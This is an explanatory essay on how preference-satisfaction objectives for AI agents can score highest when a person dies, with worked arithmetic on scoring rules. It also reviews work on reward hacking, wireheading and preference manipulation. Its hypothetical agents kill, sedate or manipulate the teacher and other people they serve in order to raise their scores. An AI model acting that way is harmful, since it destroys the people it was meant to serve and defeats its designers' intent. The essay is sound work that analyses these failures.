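# Preference-satisfaction objectives that are maximised by a person's death

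## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Many designs for artificial agents assume that an agent should give people what they want. The designer turns a person's preferences into a number, and the agent acts to make that number as high as possible. Some of these numbers are highest when the person is dead, because the dead form no new wants and, under some methods of counting, have none left unmet. The problem belongs to both AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and moral philosophy, where a similar argument about suffering dates from the 1950s.

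Suppose a very capable agent's only goal is to satisfy one person's preferences as fully as possible, and its score falls with every unmet want. The person is a retired teacher. She wants her knee to stop hurting, her son to visit more often and her history of the town to find a publisher, among many other things, and she forms new wants as fast as the agent deals with the old ones. The agent could keep her alive and work through her wants for twenty years, meeting most but missing some, since the knee is beyond repair and her son has a job abroad. Or it could kill her painlessly tonight while she sleeps. She will always have some unmet want while she is alive and none once she is dead, so the agent kills her. The person who wrote the instruction intended nothing like this.

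She also wants to go on living, probably more than she wants anything else on the list. Whether that protects her depends on how the score is calculated for preferences she held, after she dies.

### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one way the world could go above another, and it can cover events after the person's death. For example, a teacher might prefer a future in which a publisher accepts her book a year after her funeral to one in which her heirs throw out the manuscript.

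A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers and frustrated when it is not, whether or not the person ever knows. If the teacher wants her son to be safe and he is safe, that preference is satisfied even on a night when she lies awake worrying. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a survey of what powerful machines would do with various moral theories, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm also distinguish a desire that has come true from one that someone believes has come true. They too use "satisfied" to mean that the desire has come true.

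A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome or history of events. A chess program might use 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. Maximisation means choosing the action with the highest expected number. A route planner whose number is minus the travel time picks the quickest road, even if another is more scenic.

The teacher's utility function is different from the one a designer gives the agent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that, by theorems going back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function can represent any ranking of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of rationality. The teacher's function covers futures in which she dies tonight, and presumably puts them near the bottom. If a designer could copy the whole function into the agent, the agent would leave her alive. But nobody can write down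 a ranking of entire futures, and common practice in machine learning takes a shortcut. The paper notes that several standard methods model human behaviour as roughly maximising a sum of rewards over time. A designer who builds the agent's utility function in that style, by adding up how well each day meets the teacher's preferences, has to decide what a day adds when she is no longer alive. A satisfaction score is any number that a designer computes from people's preferences and gives to an agent as its utility function. The problem starts with the score's death value, which is the number it assigns to a dead person or to the days after the death.

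A degenerate optimum is an outcome that scores highest under the stated rule but defeats its purpose. Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) takes an example from an early proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a machine to bring about as many of them as possible. The easiest way to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic dolls that the system would recognise as happy. Milder cases have already happened. In one that Soares describes, an evolutionary algorithm tasked with designing an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

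Soares, drawing partly on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that an objective usually includes only a few of the things people care about, and that an optimiser will often push the others to extremes. In the teacher's case, the objective leaves out whether she is alive. Soares also argues that patching such a goal does little good, because the agent moves to the nearest strategy that the patch still allows. If the agent is forbidden to kill her, for example, it may keep her under permanent sedation instead, provided the score ignores the wants of unconscious people.

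Wireheading means raising a score by tampering with what it measures. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained a small language model to summarise news stories and used the grade it gave itself as its reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) is closer to this report's subject. It reports that agents trained on a signal representing bodily needs ended their episodes with the needs relieved and the task undone, although solving the task would have scored higher. In a wider sense, wireheading also includes tampering with the wants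 themselves, as when an agent drugs the teacher until all she wants is to lie still.

Killing the teacher differs somewhat from wireheading. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special kind of reward hacking, a broader class in which the score may correctly measure what its designers built it to measure and still be a poor proxy for what they wanted. The teacher's death fits that description fairly well, because nobody has tampered with the measurement and, if the wants of the dead do not count, she really has no unmet wants. Africa and Ting argue that wireheading calls for systems that cannot access their own reward signal, while ordinary reward hacking calls for a better objective. Better-protected sensors would therefore not prevent the teacher's death.

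### Why anyone would build a machine to satisfy preferences

Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for doing so in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. That works for chess, but he argues that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of anyone specifying an objective completely and correctly. He also argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective will try to ensure it achieves that objective, for example by acquiring resources and resisting interference. His example is the software that selects posts on social media. Its makers wanted clicks, and Russell says it learns to make users more predictable so that they click more.

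So Russell proposes to stop writing objectives down. In his alternative, the machine's only objective is to "maximize the realization of human preferences", it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask people what they want, and generally leaves it no reason to stop them from switching it off. The proposal was meant to avoid degenerate optima of the kind Soares describes. The teacher's case is awkward for it because the new objective has a degenerate optimum too.

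Russell lists a related open problem, which is how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Ending the person's life goes one step further. He also has at least part of an answer. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell wants machines to consider what people would choose if they could compare whole future lives, as if watching films of them. Hardly anyone would choose a life that ended tonight. This approach is close to copying the teacher's own utility function into the agent, and it protects her for the same reason. It is also very hard to carry out, as the summary's author complains, because no person and probably no computer could compare all the lives someone might lead.

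The thought experiment therefore applies to cruder versions of the idea, which are common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist" for a set of assumptions they find throughout work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. One is that an AI system aligned with a single person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, which is nearly word for word the instruction in the thought experiment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which is also critical of the approach, still describes it as the dominant technical paradigm.

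*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) quotes Russell's often-repeated line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell means the robot, which has a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its errand is. The death of the person waiting for the coffee can instead remove the unmet preference, because she no longer wants any.

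### Four ways death can raise a score

Satisfaction scores differ in how they handle the dead, and death can raise them by different routes.

- Preferences lapse: the score treats a dead person's preferences as no longer existing, so every unmet want disappears from the tally.
- Preferences freeze: the score goes on counting the person's last preferences, which can no longer change or multiply, and the agent has all the time it needs to work through a fixed list.
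- An average stops at its peak: the score averages satisfaction over the days a person lives, and death straight after a good stretch keeps worse days from pulling the average down.
- A dissatisfied person leaves the count: the score is an average or a minimum over a group, and it goes up when its unhappiest member drops out.

The teacher's wish to live is treated differently under each rule. If preferences lapse at death, the wish disappears just when her death would have frustrated it. If they freeze, the wish remains permanently frustrated, and the result depends on how much it weighs against all the other preferences the agent can satisfy now that she forms no new ones. An average over days lived may not count the wish at all, if it includes only how each day went while she was alive.

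### The machine that minimises suffering

The most similar early argument in machine ethics is about suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie", an unstoppably powerful being that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, everywhere and to the letter, and they consider what it would do under several theories. It seems to them that a machine with the final goal of minimising human suffering would "find a way to painlessly kill all humans: no humans, no human suffering". One of the two sources they cite for this point is the 2010 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, so the warning was in print under Russell's name well before *Human Compatible*.

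Their other source is R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Any future with people in it will contain some suffering, so a ruler who cared only about reducing human suffering ought to use the weapon. Simon Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument and traces it to 1955, when Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish against his own moral theory.

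Smart's reasoning still seems to hold if "frustrated preferences" replaces "suffering", since without people there are no frustrated preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm did not extend the argument this way. They predict that a machine that maximises the satisfaction of human desires would rewire people's brains so that everyone is fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground. They expect this because people's present preferences are incoherent, so no world could satisfy them all, and because one person's preferences often conflict with another's. Rewriting the desires would avoid both problems.

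A machine maximising a score that only subtracts for bad things kills people because the score can never rise above zero, and an empty world reaches zero at once. If the score instead adds a point for each satisfied desire, the machine keeps people alive, since the score can rise only if somebody has desires to satisfy. The suffering argument therefore applies directly to scores that count frustrated preferences and give no credit for satisfied ones. Such scores fit antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all. Scores that do give credit may still be highest if the person dies, but for a different reason, such as when the score is an average and death stops it at its peak.

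The version with one person and one agent seems to have no canonical statement or obvious author. The idea of the empty world comes from Smart, and the idea of a machine that takes a moral theory literally comes from Muehlhauser and Helm. The nearest explicit version about preferences is Wei Dai's forum post *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010). Building on another writer's question from 2007, Dai considers an AI that kills everyone alive and creates people who are easier to satisfy. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, tried to block this outcome by fixing in advance the list of people who count. A related mathematical paper from 2016, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows that an idealised agent seeks its own death if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive.

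### Two claims to keep apart

This argument tends to combine two different conclusions. The first is that certain satisfaction scores are highest when the person is dead. Anyone can check this arithmetically by writing down a score, including the value it assigns to death, and comparing the totals. The result does not depend on how much the reader thinks preferences matter.

The other, which philosophers dispute, is that preference satisfaction is a poor account of what is good for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar claim, for reasons that have little to do with death. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that some of those values may not fit on a common scale, and that an AI assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. Muehlhauser and Helm, by contrast, still recommended a preference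 theory after cataloguing disasters. Theirs was an "ideal" theory, based on what people would want under better conditions for judging rather than what they happen to want now.

To use this arithmetic against the preference-satisfaction theory, a critic must also assume that a score that is highest when the person dies represents the theory fairly. A defender of the theory can reject that assumption, arguing that killing the teacher frustrates most of what she cared about, so a score that counts her death as an improvement is wrong.

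## Worked arithmetic: which scores for one person are highest at death

Suppose the retired teacher has ten preferences of equal weight, and seven of them are satisfied. The three frustrated ones are about her knee, her son's visits and her unpublished history of the town. The table shows four of the ways a designer could turn this list into a score, assuming that her preferences lapse if she dies.

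| Score | Alive | Dead | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the number of frustrated preferences | −3 | 0 | Death |
| Number of satisfied preferences | 7 | 0 | Life |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 4 | 0 | Life |
| Share satisfied | 0.7 | 0/0 | Depends on the convention for 0/0 |

As long as she is alive and the list stays at ten, all four scores rise and fall together. Getting the history published, for example, would raise all four. The scores diverge when the list is empty, so a designer who tested the agent only on living people with lists like hers could not tell from its choices which score it was using.

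The result for satisfied minus frustrated also depends on the weights. If a frustrated preference counts c times as much as a satisfied one, the teacher's score alive is 7 − 3c, and death scores higher when c is above 7/3, or about 2.3. If a designer decides that a frustrated preference matters three times as much as a satisfied one, the teacher scores −2 alive and 0 dead.

Real people's preferences are also much harder to count. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, separates active preferences, which a person feels now, from passive ones that never cross her mind, such as the preference not to hang upside down from an elephant's trunk. People seem to have infinitely many passive preferences, and he is unsure how to count them. If the designer adds 990 of them to the teacher's list, all satisfied, the number satisfied rises to 997 and the share to 0.997. The number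 frustrated is still three, so if the score counts only frustrated preferences, killing her improves it by the same amount as before.

### Zero divided by zero

A score that measures the share of a person's preferences satisfied needs a rule for someone who has none. A programmer can easily set that rule by accident. In logic, a statement about every member of an empty set counts as true. So if the programmer defines a perfect score as "every preference the person has is satisfied", a dead person, who has no preferences, gets a perfect score.

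Ordinary software has the same problem. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a function, *sklearn.metrics.precision_score*, that computes precision, the share of items given a label by a classifier that were labelled correctly. If the classifier never used the label, precision is 0/0. According to the function's documentation, the user can choose to have it return 0, return 1, or leave the value out of any average, and the default is to return 0 with a warning. In one of the documentation's examples, a classifier puts all six items into the first of three categories. Its precision is 0.33 for that category and undefined for the other two. The average for the same classifier and data is then 0.11 if the undefined values are set to 0, 0.78 if they are set to 1, and 0.33 if they are left out.

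For the teacher, life scores higher than death (0.7 to 0) if the designer scores dead days as 0, but death scores higher (1 to 0.7) if the designer scores them as 1. If the designer leaves dead days out, the comparison depends on how the days she lived went.

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether the dead have a level of well-being. Ben Bradley argues that they have a level of zero. He imagines a man named Kris who is about to be hit by an anvil, and who could reasonably be indifferent between dying at once and dying after ten years in a coma. Bradley thinks this indifference makes sense only if Kris has a level of well-being while he is dead. Luper (2009), in a review of Bradley's book *Well-being and Death*, replies that the goods and evils Kris receives add up to zero in both futures, which is enough to explain the indifference. They would also add up to zero for a shoe,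 which has no level of well-being, just as the number 5 has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero.

Whether the value is zero or missing makes no difference to a designer who uses a sum, because the total is the same either way. It matters a great deal to a designer who uses an average, because a zero lowers the average and a missing value leaves it unchanged.

### An average that peaks early

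Suppose the agent's score is the share of the teacher's preferences satisfied each year, averaged over the years she lives. Over the next four years, the shares would be 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7.

| If her life ends after | Share in that year | Mean over years lived | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Year 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Year 3 | 0.7 | 0.733 | 2.2 |
| Year 4 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 2.9 |

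An agent that maximises the mean kills her at the end of the second year, when the mean is 0.75. An agent that maximises the sum keeps her alive, because living on raises the sum from 1.5 to 2.9. Years three and four are both better than year one, but they still lower the mean. Any year does so if its share is below the mean so far, so a good year can lower the mean when it follows an excellent one.

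The designer can fix this by always dividing by four and counting years after death as zero. Death after year two then scores 1.5/4, or 0.375, below the 0.725 for living. If an empty year counts as 1 instead, the same death scores 0.875.

The agent in this example knows what is coming, but it could gain from choosing when the person dies even without that knowledge. In 1964 Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins introduced a game in which a player tosses a fair coin until she chooses to stop, then receives the proportion of heads so far. If heads is a good year and tails a bad one, the player is like an agent that cannot influence how the years go and can only choose when they end. A player who never stops gets a proportion close to 0.5. With the best strategy, timing alone raises the expected payoff to about 0.793, according to Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of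 the Chow-Robbins game*.

The strategy is grim if each toss is a year of somebody's life and heads is a good year, because half of all lives would end after the first year. Medina and Zeilberger (2009) explain in *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question* that a player whose first toss is heads should stop at once, because the proportion of heads cannot rise above 100 per cent. With two heads and one tail, it is better to continue. Häggström and Wästlund were apparently the first to prove that it is better to stop with five heads and three tails. Their results also imply that, after eighty tosses, a player should stop with 44 heads but continue with 43.

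Human lives are limited in length and the game is not, but this makes less difference than one might expect. A player limited to four tosses still has an expected payoff of about 0.69, calculated by working backwards from the last toss. The danger is greatest early on, when a single good year can still change the average a lot.

Training the agent on people's own judgements of how good various lives are, instead of choosing a formula, could bring the problem back. In three studies, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001, *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*) found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some moderately bad years were added. An average produces both patterns and a sum produces neither,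 although the raters also gave special weight to how a life ended, which a plain average does not.

Bradley thinks the raters were mistaken. Raibley reports his argument in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, a survey of how philosophers build up the value of a life from its parts. Bradley judges how good or bad an event is for someone by comparing the person's life with the event to the life without it, so if Dean's extra years would have been pleasant, his death deprived him of them. Bradley suggests that people confuse a better story with a better life, in which case an agent that learned from their ratings would learn to improve the story.

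### Why the living keep falling short

Even if an agent met the teacher's three unmet wants, she would form new ones. Suppose she forms six a month and the agent takes half a month on average to meet each one. Then about three are open at any time (six times one half), however long the agent keeps working. An agent twice as fast would reduce that to one and a half. The number reaches zero only if the agent meets every want the moment she forms it, and even then her knee would still hurt.

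Some people add to their preferences on purpose. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, imagines that he enjoys reading about cities he has never seen, develops a wish to visit each one and adds it to a list. He might have a hundred cities on the list and see only forty before he dies. MacLean argues that it might not matter which sixty he missed. A score that counts frustrated preferences would still subtract sixty, so it would be higher if he had never formed these wishes.

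Psychology offers partial support. Diener, Lucas and Scollon describe the hedonic treadmill theory, which holds that good and bad events affect happiness only until people adapt. But the theory is about happiness, and a person can be quite happy with sixty cities unvisited. The three researchers also argue that the theory needs several revisions, one being that the level of happiness people return to is not neutral.

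niplav (2023) points out that on a purely behavioural view of preferences, every physical system has them, and a system that has settled into equilibrium seems to have achieved them. niplav considers this plainly nonsensical. A designer who inferred preferences from behaviour alone would also have to rate a dead person above a living one, because a living person never settles for long.

### When last wishes stay on the list

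So far the teacher's preferences have disappeared at her death. Suppose instead that they freeze, so that the score keeps counting her last preferences. Tomasik gives some support for this with the case of a grandfather whose dying wish, heard by only one person, is to leave his fortune to a favourite grandson. Tomasik finds the question hard but leans towards thinking that ignoring the wish would violate a real preference, because the grandfather wanted the boy to get the money, not merely to believe that he would. Whether honouring the wish benefits the dead man is a separate philosophical question.

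In this example, eight of the teacher's ten preferences are about the world, such as her son's safety and her book's publication, and the other two are to go on living and to see her grandchildren grow up. Each preference about the world has a weight of 1, and each preference about her own life has a weight of w. If she lives, the agent satisfies five of the preferences about the world and both about her life, for a score of 5 + 2w. If she dies, it eventually satisfies all eight about the world and neither about her life, for a score of 8. Living scores higher only if 5 + 2w > 8, which means w > 1.5.

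With equal weights, her death scores 8 and her survival scores 7, so the agent kills her. If her wish to live counts double, her survival scores 9 and her death still scores 8, so the agent keeps her alive.

Her death lets the agent satisfy three more preferences only if her being alive gets in the way, perhaps because her new wants take up the agent's time or because she keeps changing her mind about the old ones. If the agent could satisfy all eight while she was alive, life would score higher at any positive w. The gap may also grow with the length of the list. If she has eighty preferences about the world and the agent can satisfy fifty of them while she lives and all eighty afterwards, w has to be more than 15 for life to score higher.

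Freezing also lets the agent choose which preferences to freeze. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare objectives for AI systems whose users change over time. One objective, "final reward", judges everything that happened by what the person wants at the end. They warn that it leaves the system free to influence people, because their earlier preferences don't count. If the agent can also decide when the person dies, it doesn't need to persuade anyone. It can wait and kill the teacher on a day when she happens to want only a few modest things.

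### The objection that she does not want to die

The obvious objection is that the teacher very much wants to live, so an agent that kills her fails badly at giving her what she wants. Tomasik adopts the philosopher Peter Singer's view that killing people against their will is wrong even if they never notice, because it violates their actual preference to go on living. This view applies directly to the teacher who dies in her sleep.

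The wish to live also differs from most of the other wants on the list. MacLean observes that, unlike most desires, it does not fade as people get more of what they want, and that people with miserable lives often fight hard to stay alive. Many of the teacher's other wants also depend on her staying alive. *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (McMahan 1992) discusses the idea that death is bad for people because it prevents the satisfaction of their "categorical" desires, Bernard Williams's term for desires that carry with them a wish to be around to fulfil them. If the teacher wants to finish a second book, killing her frustrates that wish as well as the wish to live.

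Adding the wish to live to her list does not help if the designer scores each day separately. The wish is satisfied on every day she is alive and lapses when she dies, so it never counts as frustrated on any day, even if she is murdered. A score that subtracts for frustrations is therefore still −3 for each day alive and 0 for each day dead.

The solution is to score whole histories, as the teacher's utility function does. Suppose tonight the teacher gives 100 to a future with twenty more years and a healthy knee, 80 to the twenty years the agent could actually arrange, and 5 to dying in her sleep. The agent gets 80 if it helps her and 5 if it kills her. The value assigned to a day after her death no longer matters, because days aren't scored separately.

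Several philosophers have argued on other grounds that the value of a life is more than the sum of its days. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, distinguishes how well off a person is at a particular time from how good her life is as a whole. David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the second need not be the sum of the first. The preference-based approach does not require daily scores either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* restates the principle that a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the rule for aligning an AI with one person. Neither the principle nor the rule refers to days.

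The objection that she wants to live therefore succeeds whenever the score is her own ranking of whole histories and she ranks dying tonight near the bottom. In the remaining cases, her wish to live does not stop the score from being highest at her death.

### Wishes that are weak, missing or outweighed

The wish may be too weak. People want many things only on the condition that they will be alive, and wanting these things gives them no reason to stay alive. MacLean would like to spend a weekend at the beach next summer if he is still around and has the time, but he would hardly go on living for the sake of it. If most of a person's wants are like this, her death frustrates few of them.

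An agent can also mistake a strong wish for a weak one. When MacLean's mother was 85 and had Alzheimer's disease, she dismissed any talk of plans more than six months ahead as irrelevant, but she exercised regularly, ate carefully and took her medicine every day. An agent that judged her wish to live only by her plans would have concluded that she hardly had one, despite the evidence of her daily habits.

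The wish to stay alive may also be missing from the record, because people rarely ask an assistant not to kill them. A system that builds its list from requests could have thousands of entries about the teacher's groceries, her knee and her son, and none about staying alive. Tomasik raises a related doubt about Singer's view that animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time have no preference against dying. Tomasik asks why they could not have an implicit one, since people are willing to credit them with other implicit preferences, such as a mouse's preference that its pain should stop.

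A strong, recorded wish can still be outweighed, as it was in the frozen case whenever w was below 1.5. It then matters who set the weights. If w comes from the teacher's own choices, a low value means that she would give up her life to satisfy three more of her preferences about the world. Some people would do that for their children's safety, but hardly anyone would do it for a book contract. If the designer gave every preference a weight of 1 for simplicity, the agent is sacrificing her life for things she never agreed to exchange it for.

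The designer could try to rule out such trades by giving survival infinite weight. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, meaning that no quantity of one good can make up for the loss of another, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that AI safety needs them. In the frozen case, an infinite w protects the teacher however long her list is. Taken literally, it would also stop the agent from driving her to see her son, because every car journey carries some risk of death. Tomasik discusses a person who would refuse eternal bliss if it required one second of torture, and he would treat that preference as extremely strong but finite. A finite weight would let the agent drive the teacher, but some number of other preferences would then outweigh her life.

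### Changing the wish first

A capable agent might also change the wish itself. A forum user quoted in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than the universe.

Carroll and colleagues give a small example of how this can raise a system's score. An AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would hate this now, but once exposed he would want more. The system's score adds up how Bob rates each step at the time. The first exposure subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. By Bob's original wishes, the system should never have exposed him to any of it.

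The score determines whether the same trick leads to the teacher's death. In the frozen case with w at 3, she strongly wants to live. The agent might talk her down to a weight of 0.5 and then kill her, or talk her into wanting to be dead, with the full weight of 3 for each of the two preferences. It might also leave her alive and persuade her to be content with the world as it is.

| What the agent does | Satisfied weight | Minus frustrated weight | Share satisfied |
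|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her wishes alone and keeps her alive | 11 | −3 | 0.79 |
| Leaves her wishes alone and kills her | 8 | −6 | 0.57 |
| Weakens her wish to live, then kills her | 8 | −1 | 0.89 |
| Makes her want to be dead, then kills her | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes her content with the world, and keeps her alive | 14 | 0 | 1 |

Weakening the wish raises the score if the score subtracts for frustrations or takes a share, because an unmet want that she no longer cares about lowers it only a little. It doesn't raise a score that adds up satisfied weight. Reversing the wish raises all three scores. But making her content raises them just as much, so an agent that can rewrite her wants has no special reason to kill her unless her contentment is likely to wear off, which death, being permanent, would not.

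One defence is to judge every outcome by what she wants tonight, before the agent has had a chance to influence her. Persuasion followed by death would then score very low. Carroll and colleagues call this rule "initial reward" and find that it may lock people into the wants they started with. If the teacher falls seriously ill at ninety and decides against further treatment, an agent still following what she wants tonight would overrule her. The rule also doesn't remove every reason to change people. In another of their examples, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it, and the system pushes him into it anyway.

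They also propose a stricter test: the system may take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of wants the person could come to have. Killing the teacher fails this test because her present self would rather the system did nothing. Many helpful actions also fail, and in Bob's case doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

### When death is the maximum

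Death is the maximum when its score is higher than any the agent can reach with the person alive. The conditions for this depend on the kind of score.

| How the score works | Death is the maximum when | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Adds for satisfied preferences, subtracts for frustrated ones, and all lapse at death | over the rest of her life, the subtractions would exceed the additions | Specification |
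| Share satisfied at a given time, and preferences lapse | the value chosen for 0/0 is above any share the agent can reach | Specification |
| Mean over the time she lives | every way of continuing is expected to lower the mean | Specification |
| Last preferences stay on the list | the extra weight satisfied after her death exceeds the weight of her preferences about being alive | Specification if the designer set the weights, her own wants if she did |
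| Her own ranking of whole histories | she ranks an early death above every other future the agent can bring about | Her own wants |

The faults in the specification all arise because the designer chose a number with living people in mind and gave death a value without considering how it compared. In each of these cases, the agent may kill someone who would have chosen to live, which makes the death a degenerate optimum. If the agent first changes what the person wants, that is also a fault in the specification, even under the last two kinds of score, because the designer let the agent choose the preferences it would then satisfy.

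If the teacher really does rank an early death highest without the agent's influence, perhaps because she has a painful, untreatable disease, the score correctly represents what she wants. A designer might still not want the agent to act on it. MacLean notes that when someone who is not incurably ill is tired of life, people usually suspect depression or another illness and think it should be treated if possible. On an ideal preference theory, such as the one Muehlhauser and Helm recommended, a wish that treatment would remove may not count. If the wish would survive treatment and reflection, correcting the arithmetic will not make the score favour life, and anyone who thinks the agent should still refuse to act on it needs a reason other than her preferences.

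## Formal designs: what happens when the people being counted can die

An agent that serves many people can raise its score by changing who those people are. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai took up a question from the forum user DanielLC about changing people's preferences, and described three scores a designer might give an AI to maximise if it were meant to satisfy everybody.

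### Dai's three sums

Each score is the sum of certain people's ratings of a world-history, w, which is everything that ever happens. The scores differ in whose ratings they include.

- U(w) includes everyone who exists at any time in w.
- U′(w) includes everyone alive when the agent makes its decision.
- U″(w) includes everyone who was alive at one fixed time, T0.

Dai warns that an AI using U might replace everyone now alive with people who are easier to please. The victims still count in this sum because they existed in w, and they would presumably rate w very low. Killing them raises U only if it makes room for enough contented replacements.

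Suppose three people, Ann, Ben and Carol, rate the history they are heading for at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 2.0. If the AI kills them, they would rate the resulting history at, say, 0.05 each, which adds up to 0.15. If their land and food can then support two new people who rate everything at 1, the total is 2.15, which is higher than if the AI had left them alive. With room for only one new person, the total would be only 1.15. An AI that could add contented people without using anything that Ann, Ben and Carol need would have no reason to harm them.

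U′ removes the incentive because it counts the victims, who exist when the agent decides, and not their replacements, who don't yet exist. However, the agent's goal now changes whenever someone is born or dies. Dai points out that an AI able to rewrite itself would have reason to prevent this, since the future goes worse for the preferences of people alive today if the agent later serves a somewhat different group. So the AI would replace U′ with U″, setting T0 to the present moment, and the preferences of whoever was alive then would shape the rest of history. Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want that.

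One reader replied that only a badly programmed AI would make the switch, because U′ and U″ are different functions of time and swapping one for the other would generally give a worse result by the standard of U′. Dai is right if the agent judges the whole future by the preferences of the people alive when it decides. If the agent instead adds up the ratings that each successive population will give, it has no reason to lock anything in, but it again gains by making sure that later populations are easy to please.

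Dai also mentions an approach by the economist Robin Hanson that counts everyone's preferences, including those of people who could exist but never will, though it isn't clear how to weight them. Another reader noted that if every possible utility function had equal weight, they would cancel out, since each function has an opposite. Another suggestion was to create the beings that existing people would like to exist, and then satisfy those beings' preferences too.

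### Hibbard's design, step by step

Bill Hibbard described a much more detailed design in his 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and expanded it in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015). He splits the system into two agents. One only watches the world and learns a model of it, including a model of each person. It learns how people respond to actions by watching many limited assistants interact with them. Each assistant talks to a single person, and Hibbard reasons that an assistant that knows only one person can't learn to manipulate a society.

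The other agent takes actions, and its designers give it an explicit list of the people alive when it starts. For each possible future, it uses its model of each person to produce a rating between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings. It doesn't ask the real people because there are far too many futures. For a small child, it uses its models of the parents or guardians instead.

Hibbard begins with a version in which the modelled person rates her own recent experience in the future being evaluated. The obvious flaw is that an agent that can change people can change their ratings. He illustrates this with a drawing of an AI performing brain surgery on a man so that it gets its reward whether or not it helps him.

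So he changes who does the rating. In the revised version, the agent lets its model of the person as she is today explore a simulation of the future, with sights and sounds, and give it a number. Making the person easier to please next year therefore gains nothing, as when everything is judged by what the teacher wants tonight. Replacing people gains nothing either, because new people aren't on the fixed list, even if they are delighted with everything.

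The design removes the automatic reward for changing people but doesn't forbid the agent to change them, and today's people might still like a future in which they have different values. In a later comparison of his work with Russell's, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard 2019), he calls it "an interesting question" how they would rate such futures.

Finally, Hibbard wants the agent to give more weight to people with low ratings. He passes each rating through a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens out, like a square root. Raising Carol's rating from 0.3 to 0.4 then adds more to the score than raising Ann's from 0.9 to 1.

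### Four ways to score the dead

Eventually somebody on the list will die, and the agent will need a number for that person or a rule for doing without one. Hibbard discusses four possibilities, much the same as those facing researchers when a patient dies during a clinical trial. The table applies them to Carol, assuming for simplicity that Ann's and Ben's ratings stay the same.

| What the score does about Carol | Average | Lowest rating |
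|---|---|---|
| Carol is alive | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Carol is dead: drop her from the list | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Carol is dead: score her 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Carol is dead: keep her last value of 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Carol is dead: give her more than her last value, say 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

Hibbard warns that dropping the dead from the average could lead the agent to kill people with low ratings. The average rises whenever someone below it dies. After Carol dies, the average is 0.85, so Ben, at 0.8, is now below it, and killing him raises it to 0.9. However long the list is, the agent does best when only the most satisfied person is left. Hibbard's flattening curve doesn't change this. With square roots, the score still rises from 0.80 to 0.92 when Carol dies.

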